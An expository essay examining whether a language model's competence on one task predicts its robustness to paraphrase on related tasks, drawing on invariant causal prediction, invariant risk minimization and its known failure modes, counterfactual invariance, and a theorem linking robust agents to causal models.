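# Does competence on one language task predict robustness to rewording on related tasks?

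## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict words. People use such programs to answer questions, sort documents and write. A model is robust to rewording on a task if its correct answers stay correct when someone rewords the question. Many models are not. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, studied how well BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in sentences, could name the category a thing belongs to. BERT's accuracy was 68% when the thing was singular ("an apple is a ___") and 44% when it was plural ("apples are ___"), according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024).

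Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, suggested a way to predict such failures. They call a model competent, roughly, when it reaches its answers using the features that actually determine them. In an appendix on future work, they ask whether high competence on one task goes with robustness to rewording on other tasks that depend on several of the same features. This is the cross-task hypothesis. They call it "likely true" and justify it in half a sentence, by appeal to the theory of causally invariant prediction, a branch of statistics about which relationships hold when circumstances change. As a caveat, the same sentence cites a 2020 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues on the risks of one method built on that theory.

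If the hypothesis holds, they suggest, an evaluator could group related tasks into clusters, measure a model's competence on some of them, and forecast its robustness on the rest. The same forecast might cover other weaknesses, such as errors that appear when a misleading pattern in the training text no longer holds. They add that this depends on a suitable experimental set-up for measuring competence. They did not test the hypothesis. Their experiments compare competence with accuracy on the same task, for BERT and one similar model, and do not measure either model's robustness to rewording on a second task.

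Any question can be worded in more ways than anyone can test, and the wordings that cause errors are hard to spot. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares paraphrases that led a question-answering model into error with paraphrases that did not, and finds that sentence length does not clearly distinguish the two groups. The harmful paraphrases were only slightly longer and had moderately more complex syntax. If a measurement on one task predicted robustness on related tasks, evaluators could avoid an open-ended search for harmful wordings.

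### What fixes the answer

The term "competence" comes from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know of their language from how they use it on a given occasion, when they may be distracted. Davies and colleagues apply the idea to models by asking what knowledge a task requires. If fluent speakers rely on the same properties of a sentence in every context where they perform a task, then those properties determine the right answer and the rest of the sentence is irrelevant.

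Their main example is the sentence "orangutans are primates", where the task is to choose the verb. The verb is "are" because the subject is plural, and it stays the same if a phrase is added, as in "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates". Grammatical number is a *causal property* of this task, meaning a feature of the input that determines the correct answer. The added phrase is an *environmental property*, which shapes the input but does not determine the answer.

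The same sentence can serve a different task, in which the last word is blanked out and the answer is the category that orangutans belong to. "Primates" and "apes" are both correct, and both categories remain correct if the question becomes "an orangutan is a ___". The answer now depends on hypernymy, the relation between a word and a more general word that covers it. Grammatical number, which determined the answer when the task was to choose a verb, is now an environmental property.

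Davies and colleagues write this down as a process that generates both the text and its correct answer:

$$X \sim \Pr(X \mid Z_C, Z_E), \qquad Y \sim \Pr(Y \mid Z_C)$$

Here $X$ is the text, $Y$ is the correct answer, $Z_C$ denotes the causal properties and $Z_E$ the environmental ones. Both kinds of property affect the text, but only the causal ones affect the answer. A model receives only $X$, so it must infer any properties it uses from the text, and it need not use $Z_C$.

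The split is an idealization, and someone has to define it for each task. It is imperfect even for verb choice. British English accepts both "the team is" and "the team are", so the number of the noun does not fully determine the verb. For most sentences, though, the split is clear enough to use.

A *meaning-preserving rewrite* changes the wording or format of an input without changing the correct answer. A *meaning-altering edit* is a small change to the input that changes the correct answer. The same edit can be either one, depending on the task. For example, changing "orangutans" to "an orangutan" keeps the answer the same if the task is to name the category, but changes it if the task is to choose the verb form.

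### How a model can be right for the wrong reason

The equation allows environmental properties to correlate with causal ones. An environmental property can then correlate with the correct answer without helping to determine it, which is called a *spurious correlation*. For example, one of Davies and colleagues' test sentences is "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", and the answer is "device". A model could predict "device" because the word often appears near "light" in ordinary text, without representing what kind of thing a laser is.

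A program can score well on a test of categories without any information about the things it categorizes. Suppose a test asks for the category of 50 animals and 50 tools, and counts "animal" and "animals" as the same answer. If 45 of the animals happen to appear in the plural ("orangutans are ___") and 45 of the tools in the singular ("a hammer is a ___"), a program that answers "animal" to every plural and "tool" to every singular will score 90%.

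If we rewrite the test so that every plural becomes singular and every singular becomes plural, the correct answers stay the same, but the program's score drops to 10%.

The original test and the rewritten one are two *environments*, settings that differ in how the environmental properties are distributed but share the same link from causal properties to the answer. That is, $\Pr(Y \mid Z_C)$ is the same in both and $\Pr(Z_E \mid Z_C)$ is not. An orangutan is an animal in either test, but animals appear in the plural 90% of the time in the original and 10% of the time in the rewrite. The kind of thing the noun refers to is therefore an *invariant predictor*, meaning that its relation to the correct answer is the same in every environment. Grammatical number is not, because a plural noun refers to an animal 90% of the time in the original and 10% of the time in the rewrite.

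An *intervention* sets one property to a chosen value and holds the others fixed, such as switching each noun between singular and plural while keeping the noun itself. Changing only one property is hard in text. Going from "orangutans are" to "an orangutan is" also changes the verb, adds an article and makes the sentence a word longer. Davies and colleagues instead intervene inside the model, altering its internal representation of a property partway through the computation, though this has its own difficulties.

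### Accuracy, consistency and competence

Three scores describe how a model does on a test with several wordings. *Accuracy* is the share of items it answers correctly in a given wording. *Consistency* is the share of items on which it gives the same answer to every version, right or wrong. *Strict accuracy* is the share it answers correctly in every version. Applied to the animals and tools, with the original and the rewritten question as the two versions, they come apart completely:

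| How the program answers | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Consistency | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" if plural, "tool" if singular | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "animal" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| By what the noun refers to | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By what the noun refers to, with the two answers swapped | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The program that always answers "animal" has a counterpart in real research. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested factual knowledge with 328 phrasings of 38 relations, compiled and checked by experts. One pair was "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". A baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

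The larger version of BERT reached 48.1% accuracy in the standard wording, 61.1% consistency and 29.5% strict accuracy. So the model got many facts right in the standard wording but wrong in at least one other. The consistency figure is somewhat generous, because Elazar and colleagues counted the share of *pairs* of wordings that drew the same answer. If seven of a fact's eight wordings draw the same answer, the fact scores 75% on their measure, but it would score zero if all eight had to agree.

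*Competence* is the degree to which a model's answers depend on a task's causal properties and on nothing else. A fully competent model keeps its answer when an environmental property changes, and changes its answer when a change in a causal property alters the correct one. The program that always answers "animal" meets only the first condition, since it still answers "animal" when "hammer" replaces "orangutan". It can therefore get a perfect consistency score despite this failure.

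The program in the bottom row of the table sorts animals from tools without fail but then swaps the two names. Its answers are always wrong, but they depend only on the causal property, so by the definition it is fully competent. Neither competence nor accuracy therefore guarantees the other. Like the definition, the score that Davies and colleagues compute in practice makes no use of correct answers.

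Real models fall between these extremes. Davies and colleagues count BERT as incompetent at naming categories because its score drops so much, from 68% to 44%, when the wording switches from singular to plural. They allow that BERT's answers might come entirely from features like grammatical number, or partly from a representation of hypernymy that such features interfere with. The drop is much smaller than the collapse in the table's top row, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding out requires looking at what the model computes, which is why they wanted a measure of competence separate from test scores.

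### Three claims that are easy to confuse

With these terms in hand, it is possible to pull apart three statements that sound much alike:

- Accuracy on a task predicts robustness to rewording on the same task.
- Competence on a task predicts robustness to rewording on the same task.
- Competence on one task predicts robustness to rewording on another task with the same causal properties.

Only the last is the cross-task hypothesis.

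The claim about accuracy is not true of every possible model. The program that relies on grammatical number scores 90% but fails on every item when the wording changes. The claim may still hold as a rule of thumb for the models people build, and there is plenty of data on whether it does. None of that data bears directly on competence, which the studies mostly don't measure.

When competence and robustness are measured on the same task, the link between them follows largely from the definition of competence. A rewrite that preserves meaning and changes only environmental properties cannot change a fully competent model's answer. That answer can still be wrong, as the program with the swapped names shows, so a robustly correct model needs accuracy as well. If a model is only partly competent, or its competence is measured roughly, the link to robustness has to be tested by experiment.

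The definition does not help once a second task is involved. Suppose the second task is to choose "this" or "these" in "___ orangutans live in Borneo". Grammatical number decides the answer, just as it decides the verb in "orangutans are primates". The cross-task hypothesis predicts that a model competent at choosing verbs will also pick "these" reliably, whether the next words are "orangutans" or "large red orangutans". That may well be true, but the model could also choose verbs by the number of the subject and choose between "this" and "these" by which more often comes before "large". It would then be competent with verbs, but that competence would not predict its performance on the other task. The prediction depends on the model using grammatical number in both tasks.

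The hypothesis also doesn't cover tasks that share only their sentences. For example, choosing the verb and naming the category can both start from "orangutans are primates", but the two tasks share no causal property. A competent model must respond to grammatical number when choosing the verb and ignore it when naming the category, so success at the first task is no reason to expect robustness on the second.

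Davies and colleagues leave two things open that matter for any test. They refer to tasks that share "several" causal properties but do not say how many are enough, and choosing verbs and choosing "this" or "these" share just one. They also do not say whether the correlation is across models or across tasks within a single model. If it is across models, ranking twenty of them by competence at choosing verbs should give a similar ranking for robustness at choosing "this" or "these". If it is across tasks, a model should be more robust on tasks closely related to those it is competent at than on distant ones. Either correlation could hold without the other. Someone deciding which model to buy needs the correlation across models, while someone who wants to know where their current model will fail needs the correlation across tasks.

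## What causal invariance theory establishes

Davies and colleagues cite the theory of causally invariant prediction in support of the cross-task hypothesis. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces the theory to 1943, when the economist Trygve Haavelmo observed that a quantity keeps the same relation to its direct causes when other circumstances change. Statisticians didn't make much use of the reverse inference, from stable relations to causes, until some seven decades later.

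### Finding causes from what stays the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned that inference into a procedure. An analyst has a target $Y$, some features $X_1, \dots, X_p$ that might cause it, and data from two or more environments. The analyst does not need to know what changed between the environments. Peters and colleagues assume that some set of features, $S^*$, satisfies

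$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e) \quad \text{in every environment } e,$$

where $g$ is the same function everywhere, and $\varepsilon^e$ is noise that has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the features in $S^*$. The features themselves can have any distribution. This is the fixed link from causal properties to the answer, $\Pr(Y \mid Z_C)$, in new notation, except that the analyst now has to find out which features belong in it.

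The direct causes of $Y$ satisfy the assumption if the environments do not act on $Y$ directly and no hidden factor influences both $Y$ and its causes. The assumption can fail for verb choice, for example, because American and British newspapers follow different rules for nouns like "team", so the link from subject to verb differs between them.

The analyst tests whether each possible set of features has the same relation to $Y$ in all environments. The procedure discards the sets that fail and returns the features that appear in every remaining set. For example, the first environment could be the test from the previous section, with 50 animals and 50 tools, where 90% of the animals and 10% of the tools were plural. The second could be a test with 70 animals and 30 tools, where 10% of the animals and 90% of the tools are plural.

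| Set of features | Relation to the answer, first test | Relation to the answer, second test | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% of all items are animals | 70% of all items are animals | No |
| Grammatical number | 90% of plurals are animals | 21% of plurals are animals | No |
| What the noun refers to | Determines the answer | Determines the answer | Yes |
| Both | Determine the answer | Determine the answer | Yes |

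The only feature in both surviving sets is what the noun refers to, so the procedure returns that feature and drops grammatical number. This result depends on the share of animals changing between the tests. If the second test also had 50 animals and 50 tools, the share would be the same in both, and the empty set would survive. The empty set shares no features with any other set, so the procedure would return nothing.

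Peters and colleagues prove one main guarantee. If $\hat{S}$ is the set that the procedure returns, and each test wrongly discards a stable set with probability at most $\alpha$ (say 5%), then

$$\Pr(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

As long as the test does not wrongly discard the true set $S^*$, $S^*$ is one of the remaining sets, so any feature common to all of them must be in it. The procedure therefore rarely returns a false cause, but it can easily miss true ones, and with data from only one environment it returns none. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues show that the procedure finds every direct cause given enough data and, for each feature, an environment in which only that feature is intervened on, which is a demanding condition for most datasets.

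In practice the procedure is very cautious. Bühlmann describes applying it to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements from ordinary yeast and 1,479 from strains that each lacked one gene. The procedure found eight causal links, six of which matched strong effects in held-out experiments. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show that deciding whether any useful invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and a linear model, so probably no method is fast on every large problem.

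### Why causal predictors do best in the worst case

Invariance is also good for prediction, in a particular sense. Suppose someone wants a linear rule with coefficients $b$ whose error is as small as possible in whichever environment is worst for it:

$$\arg\min_b \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every environment that leaves the mechanism that generates $Y$ unchanged, however much it changes the features. Bühlmann explains that the solution is the causal rule, which gives each direct cause its true coefficient and every other feature a coefficient of zero.

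An example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows why. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } 10, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

The most accurate rule in this environment is $\tfrac{1}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}X_2$, with a mean squared error of about 0.9. It relies almost entirely on the effect, $X_2$, because $X_2$ is a much less noisy predictor of $Y$ than $X_1$ is. The causal rule, which uses $X_1$ alone, has a mean squared error of 10. In an environment that fixes $X_2$ at one million, the first rule's predictions miss by about 900,000, while the causal rule's mean squared error is still 10. Since nothing limits how far an environment can push $X_2$, any rule that gives it weight can have an arbitrarily large error.

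This guarantee concerns extreme shifts, and an invariant rule can predict less accurately than other rules when the shift is mild. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels. In one environment 95% of the animals appear on their usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels), and in another 70% do. An invariant rule ignores the background because its relation to the animal varies. But in any new environment where the usual background appears more than half the time, a rule that also used the background could do better. Bühlmann describes a compromise, anchor regression, for shifts of limited strength. The stronger the shifts the analyst wants protection against, the further the rule moves from ordinary regression.

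Rewordings can be mild or severe shifts. Most paraphrases users type are probably mild, so the model with the best average accuracy over everyday wordings is not necessarily the most invariant one. The worst-case result is more useful to someone worried about the rare wording that makes a model fail.

### A feature that falls from 90% to 10%

The same trade-off appears in classification. Suppose a company trains a program to sort messages into complaints and queries, using an archive, half complaints and half queries, that clerks labelled by hand. The clerks were sometimes careless, so what a message describes agrees with its label only 80% of the time. The filing software then printed a code at the foot of each message, A for complaints and B for queries. It sometimes misprinted, so the code agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the misprints were independent of the clerks' mistakes.

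Later the company installs new software that swaps the two codes. The clerks work as before, so the content still agrees with the label 80% of the time, but the code now agrees with it only 10% of the time. Out of every 100 messages:

| What agrees with the label | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Content and code | 72 | 8 |
| Content only | 8 | 72 |
| Code only | 18 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 18 |
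| **Accuracy of following the content** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Accuracy of following the code** | **90%** | **10%** |

Combining the two features doesn't help in the archive. Content and code disagree on 26 messages, and the code is right on 18 of those, so the best rule for the archive is to follow the code every time. A program trained for accuracy alone will learn this rule, and its accuracy will drop from 90% to 10% when the software changes, while a program that follows the content stays at 80%.

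A more accurate program is therefore not necessarily more invariant. Anyone who compared the two programs by their accuracy on the archive would pick the one that is about to fail. This can happen when a surface feature predicts the label better than the causal feature does, as in the archive. In the test of animals and tools, the program that relied on what the noun refers to was also the most accurate. How often real language tasks resemble the archive is an empirical question.

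### Training for invariance

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to train a program that avoids features like the code. Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average error. Their method, invariant risk minimization, keeps the environments separate and adds a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

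Here $\Phi$ is a representation that turns an input into features, $w$ is a classifier that turns those features into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$. The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every training environment, given the features from $\Phi$.

Suppose the company has a second archive, in which the code agrees with the label 80% of the time. When the code is A, the best classifier that reads only the code should give a 90% probability of a complaint in the first archive and 80% in the second. No single classifier can do both, so a representation made of the code violates the constraint. A classifier that reads only the content should give 80% in both archives, so a representation made of the content satisfies it. This result requires $R^e$ to score probabilities. If $R^e$ only counted wrong answers, predicting the label that the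 code indicates would be the best use of the code in both archives, and the code would satisfy the constraint too.

The constraint is hard to enforce directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the prediction and $w$ is a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. The penalty measures how quickly the error in an environment would change if $w$ moved away from 1. If changing $w$ would noticeably reduce the error, the predictions are too strong or too weak for that environment. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for invariance.

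"Invariant Risk Minimization" describes an experiment in which a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly at most 75% of the time. The digit's colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
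|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant training lowered accuracy by about 17 points where the colours were helpful and raised it by about 50 where they were misleading. Its accuracy was fairly close to that of a network that never saw the colours.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. They looked for a similar theorem for nonlinear models, which include language models, but did not find one. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020), which Davies and colleagues cite as a caveat, describes how the method can fail.

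### A paraphrase as an intervention

The results so far concern whole environments, but rewording changes one question at a time. Davies and colleagues write $Z_C$ for the causal properties and $Z_E$ for the environmental properties that together produce a text. A paraphrase keeps $Z_C$ fixed and changes $Z_E$, so it is an intervention on environmental properties.

Write $z_C(x)$ for the causal properties of a text $x$. Suppose that a model $f$ uses nothing else, so that $f(x) = h(z_C(x))$ for some function $h$. If $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$, then

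$$z_C(x') = z_C(x), \quad \text{because a paraphrase changes only environmental properties, and so}$$

$$f(x') = h(z_C(x')) = h(z_C(x)) = f(x).$$

The model cannot change its answer, no matter how many environmental properties the paraphrase changes or whether the new wording appeared in training.

The proof assumes that the model identifies the causal properties correctly in every wording. A model that chooses verbs only by the number of the noun it identifies as the subject can violate this assumption. In "orangutans, a genus of apes, ___ primates", it might identify "genus" as the subject and choose "is". It uses the right kind of property, but the added phrase changes the value it assigns to that property, and therefore its answer. A fully competent model has to identify the causal property correctly as well as use it.

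Real paraphrases also change more than the notation suggests. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions that each describe a patient. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and rewording a single sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%. The difference is within chance, so the first result isn't by itself evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. The researchers argue that every edit to a text changes word choice, syntax and much else along with the property the experimenter cares about.

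This does not affect the proof, which allows any number of environmental changes at once. But it makes it hard to tell *which* property a model relies on, because anything the edit changed could have caused a different answer. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a plain paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical decisions this way, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than that of paraphrasing. The same method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it can detect a real effect.

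The 14.1% is informative by itself because a model that relied only on causal properties, and identified them correctly, would have changed no answers when a sentence was reworded, apart from any random variation in its output.

### Whether the text causes the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this kind of robustness a formal definition. Let $Z$ be a property that should not affect the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. They call a predictor $f$ *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ when a change in $Z$ alone never alters its output:

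$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z',$$

leaving aside cases of probability zero. For example, a program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive should give the same verdict on "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

Swapping one word in a text is easy, but other changes, such as rewriting a whole review so that only its sentiment differs, are often difficult to automate. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of invariance in ordinary data, where each text exists in only one version. They found that which sign to look for depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

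Star ratings of films are a case where the label causes the text. A critic has an opinion, which the stars record, and writes a review to express it. The film's genre also affects the text but should not affect the prediction. Suppose horror films in the data tend to get low ratings. A good predictor that ignores genre will still predict lower ratings for horror films on average, because their actual ratings are lower. But among films with the *same* rating $Y$, its predictions $f(X)$ from the review text $X$ should have the same distribution in every genre $Z$. This condition is written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, where $\perp$ means "is independent of".

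Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. Suppose the irrelevant property is the review's sentiment. Sentiment and votes can be correlated even if neither affects the other, for example if books get more positive reviews and people who buy books also give more helpful votes. A predictor that ignores sentiment should then have the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews overall, or $f(X) \perp Z$. Its predictions can still differ between positive and negative reviews with the same number of votes. A positive review may have received some of its votes because it is about a book, so its text may not be as good as that of a negative review with equally many votes.

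(If the association comes from how someone selected the data, and not from a shared cause such as product type, the sign can be the one for star ratings even when the text causes the label.)

Getting the direction wrong can make a model less robust. Veitch and colleagues trained versions of BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that they carried an irrelevant signal, and trained BERT to predict the review's score, a case where the label causes the text. When they switched the signal, the model trained with the matching penalty changed as few as 1.4% of its predictions, compared with 2.8% at best for the mismatched penalty. In another experiment, where the model had to tell from a review whether the product was clothing, the mismatched penalty made it more sensitive to a swap of positive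 and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

They also changed how strongly sentiment correlated with the label. As the correlation reversed, the accuracy of models without a penalty fell steeply, and on helpfulness votes it became worse than guessing. Models with the matching penalty did better in the new environments and slightly worse in the original one, much like the program that follows the content of a message.

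Their theory supports this under certain conditions. If a new environment changes only the non-causal association between $Z$ and the label, keeping the causal relations and the overall label proportions, and some further assumptions hold, then the most accurate invariant predictor in training is also the most accurate invariant predictor in the new environment. A predictor that is not invariant may still be more accurate. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore this extra detail too, although it would be useful in every environment.

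In a language task, it is not always clear whether the text causes the answer, the answer causes the text, or neither. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label texts, the text usually causes the label. Language models, however, first learn by predicting some parts of a text from other parts, and causation between those parts may run either way. In Davies and colleagues' equation, the causal properties produce both the text and the answer, so neither causes the other. The two-line proof holds in all these cases because it depends only on what the model uses. The direction matters for training a model to be invariant or for checking invariance without rewriting any text, but an evaluator who can write good paraphrases can test directly whether a model meets the definition.

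Veitch and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their methods to tasks such as question answering. One difficulty is that two free-form answers can agree even when their wording differs. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) deals with this by requiring similar task-relevant behaviour, rather than identical text, when only the demographic details in a prompt change. It also argues that standard reward-based training methods for language models do not enforce this invariance.

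### From robustness back to causal knowledge

The arguments so far go from causal features to robustness. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem in the other direction, from robustness to causal features. The theorem is about agents, meaning any system that makes a decision to maximise some measure of success. A classifier counts as an agent, with its label as the decision and its accuracy as the measure.

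An agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected success falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift in a very large family, someone could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that influences success, including ones the agent never observes. The model is exact when $\delta$ is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small.

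The proof finds the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose decision A beats decision B by an amount $a$ under one shift, and loses to it by an amount $b$ under another. If the second shift happens with probability $p$ and the first one otherwise, A's expected advantage is $(1-p)a - pb$, which is zero at $p = a/(a+b)$. If an optimal agent switches from A to B at $p = 0.25$, then $b$ is three times $a$. By repeating this with enough mixtures of shifts, one can work out which variables affect which others, and how strongly.

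The theorem has several conditions:

- The family of shifts includes every *local* intervention on every variable in the environment, and every random mixture of them. An intervention is local if it changes a variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant.
- The agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines success. This is true of answering a quiz question, but not of playing a game.
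- Some shifts change which decision is best.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned ones in which a variable's influence on expected success happens to cancel out.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes without being told would cope at least as well if it were told. They expected that the restriction on the agent's decision could be removed, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential tasks where decisions affect the environment.

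A model can pass a paraphrase test without having learned the causes. The program that always answers "animal" gives the same answer under every paraphrase, but it contains no knowledge of animals. The theorem does not apply to this program, because its regret becomes large when a shift fills the test with tools. To infer causal knowledge from robustness, an evaluator also needs shifts that change the right answer, in principle all of them. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller family of shifts still implies some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

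The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain enough information to rebuild a causal model. This is compatible with many internal designs, so it doesn't locate that knowledge inside the agent. Richens and Everitt also prove that a good enough causal model is sufficient for choosing well under any other measure of success on the same variables. A system that uses the model on a second task could therefore, in principle, be robust there too.

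## Why a trained model may not be invariant

The theory so far assumes a predictor that already uses the causal properties or an agent that is already robust. The cross-task hypothesis is about trained models, and training may produce neither. Davies and colleagues acknowledge this by citing *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, in which Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski ask when the training method of Arjovsky and colleagues finds an invariant predictor.

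### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues study artificial data for which they know the right answer. The label $y$ is $1$ with a fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise. It comes with invariant features $z_c$ and environmental features $z_e$, and the learner sees only a mixture of them, $x$:

$$z_c = y\,\mu_c + \sigma_c\,\varepsilon_c, \qquad z_e = y\,\mu_e + \sigma_e\,\varepsilon_e, \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

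Each feature is the label times some average, plus noise. The terms $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_e$ are normally distributed with variance 1, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_e$ scale the noise. The averages $\mu_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ differs between environments and can change sign. The function $f$ mixes the features without losing any information. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ training environments and knows which environment each example came from, so a shortage of examples cannot explain a failure.

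The best invariant predictor recovers $z_c$ and ignores $z_e$. When everything is linear, whether invariant risk minimization finds this predictor depends on the number of training environments, $E$, and the number of environmental features, $d_e$. If $E > d_e$, every useful predictor that satisfies the method's constraint ignores the environmental features. If $E \leq d_e$, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has lower training error than the invariant one, so the method selects it. Both results can fail in rare, finely tuned cases.

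Suppose a program has to judge whether film reviews are positive, and half of them are. It has one invariant feature, a noisy measure of the critic's opinion, which averages 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. It also has two environmental features, the use of exclamation marks and emojis. On website A, positive reviews average 2 for exclamation marks and 0.5 for emojis. On website B, they average 0.5 for exclamation marks and 2 for emojis. Negative reviews have the same averages with a minus sign, and the noise in every feature has variance 1.

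Exclamation marks alone violate the constraint because they are more informative on website A than on website B. Emojis alone also violate it because they are more informative on B than on A. But the sum of the two satisfies the constraint, because it averages 2.5 on both websites and so the best way to use it is the same on both. Suppose that on website C people use exclamation marks and emojis mostly to complain, so that the averages for positive reviews are −2 and −0.5.

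| What the program uses | Accuracy, websites A and B | Accuracy, website C |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's opinion | 84% | 84% |
| Exclamation marks plus emojis | 96% | 4% |
| Both | 98% | 15% |

Training on A and B by invariant risk minimization would produce the program in the bottom row, which has the lowest error of any linear rule that satisfies the constraint. Ordinary training of a linear rule on the pooled reviews would produce the same program.

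A third training website would help. If positive reviews there averaged 2 on both environmental features, the sum of the two features would average 4 instead of 2.5. No weighting of the two would then be equally informative on all three websites, which leaves only the critic's opinion. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights on the $d_e$ environmental features must satisfy, so a solution exists when there are $d_e$ environments or fewer.

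A task with 10 invariant and 100 environmental features therefore needs 101 training environments. The earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires even more, about 1,090 if each input is a list of 1,000 numbers. With fewer than 101 environments, a predictor that uses *only* environmental features can also have a lower training error than the invariant one, as in the middle row of the table, if those features are informative enough. In the numerical examples of Rosenfeld and colleagues, this remained possible until the number of environments was close to the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant ones, or about 90 here.

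By this count, the experiment with coloured digits was an easy case, because it had two training environments and only one environmental feature, colour (though the theorem does not strictly cover its nonlinear network). Text is much harder, since wordings differ in length, tense, formality, spelling and much else. Real datasets also contain few environments. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used six standard datasets with between four and eight environments each.

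### Looking invariant in training

Neural networks are nonlinear, and for nonlinear predictors even a large number of training environments may not be enough to ensure invariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an example's environmental features are close to the average of some training environment. Otherwise it uses all the features, with the weights that ordinary training would give them.

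With 100 environmental features, 10 training environments and noise of variance 1, one such predictor, by their formulas, matches the best invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training examples. A typical example lies about 10 units from its environment's average. In a new environment whose average is at least 45 units from every training average, for either label, the predictor instead matches the ordinary one on more than 99.9% of examples. If the environmental correlations there are also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong on more than 97% of examples.

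This predictor's flaw barely increases the penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues use in place of their constraint, because the predictor is invariant on nearly every training example. The number of examples a learner would need to distinguish it from a truly invariant predictor grows exponentially with $d_e$.

This shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training finds it. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the method to often favor the bad solution, because it has lower error on the few training examples that it treats differently. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) also provides some evidence from real networks, finding that many algorithms learned representations that were invariant across the training environments but not in new ones.

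### What this means for language models

Language models learn to predict words from pooled text, with no labelled environments and no penalty for using features whose meaning varies, so they are not trained by invariant risk minimization. The theorems show that invariant risk minimization can fail to avoid environmental properties, even though it was designed to avoid them. They don't show that language models rely on such properties, but the theory gives no reason to think that ordinary word prediction avoids them more reliably. The theory describes what an invariant predictor would do but doesn't show that training finds one.

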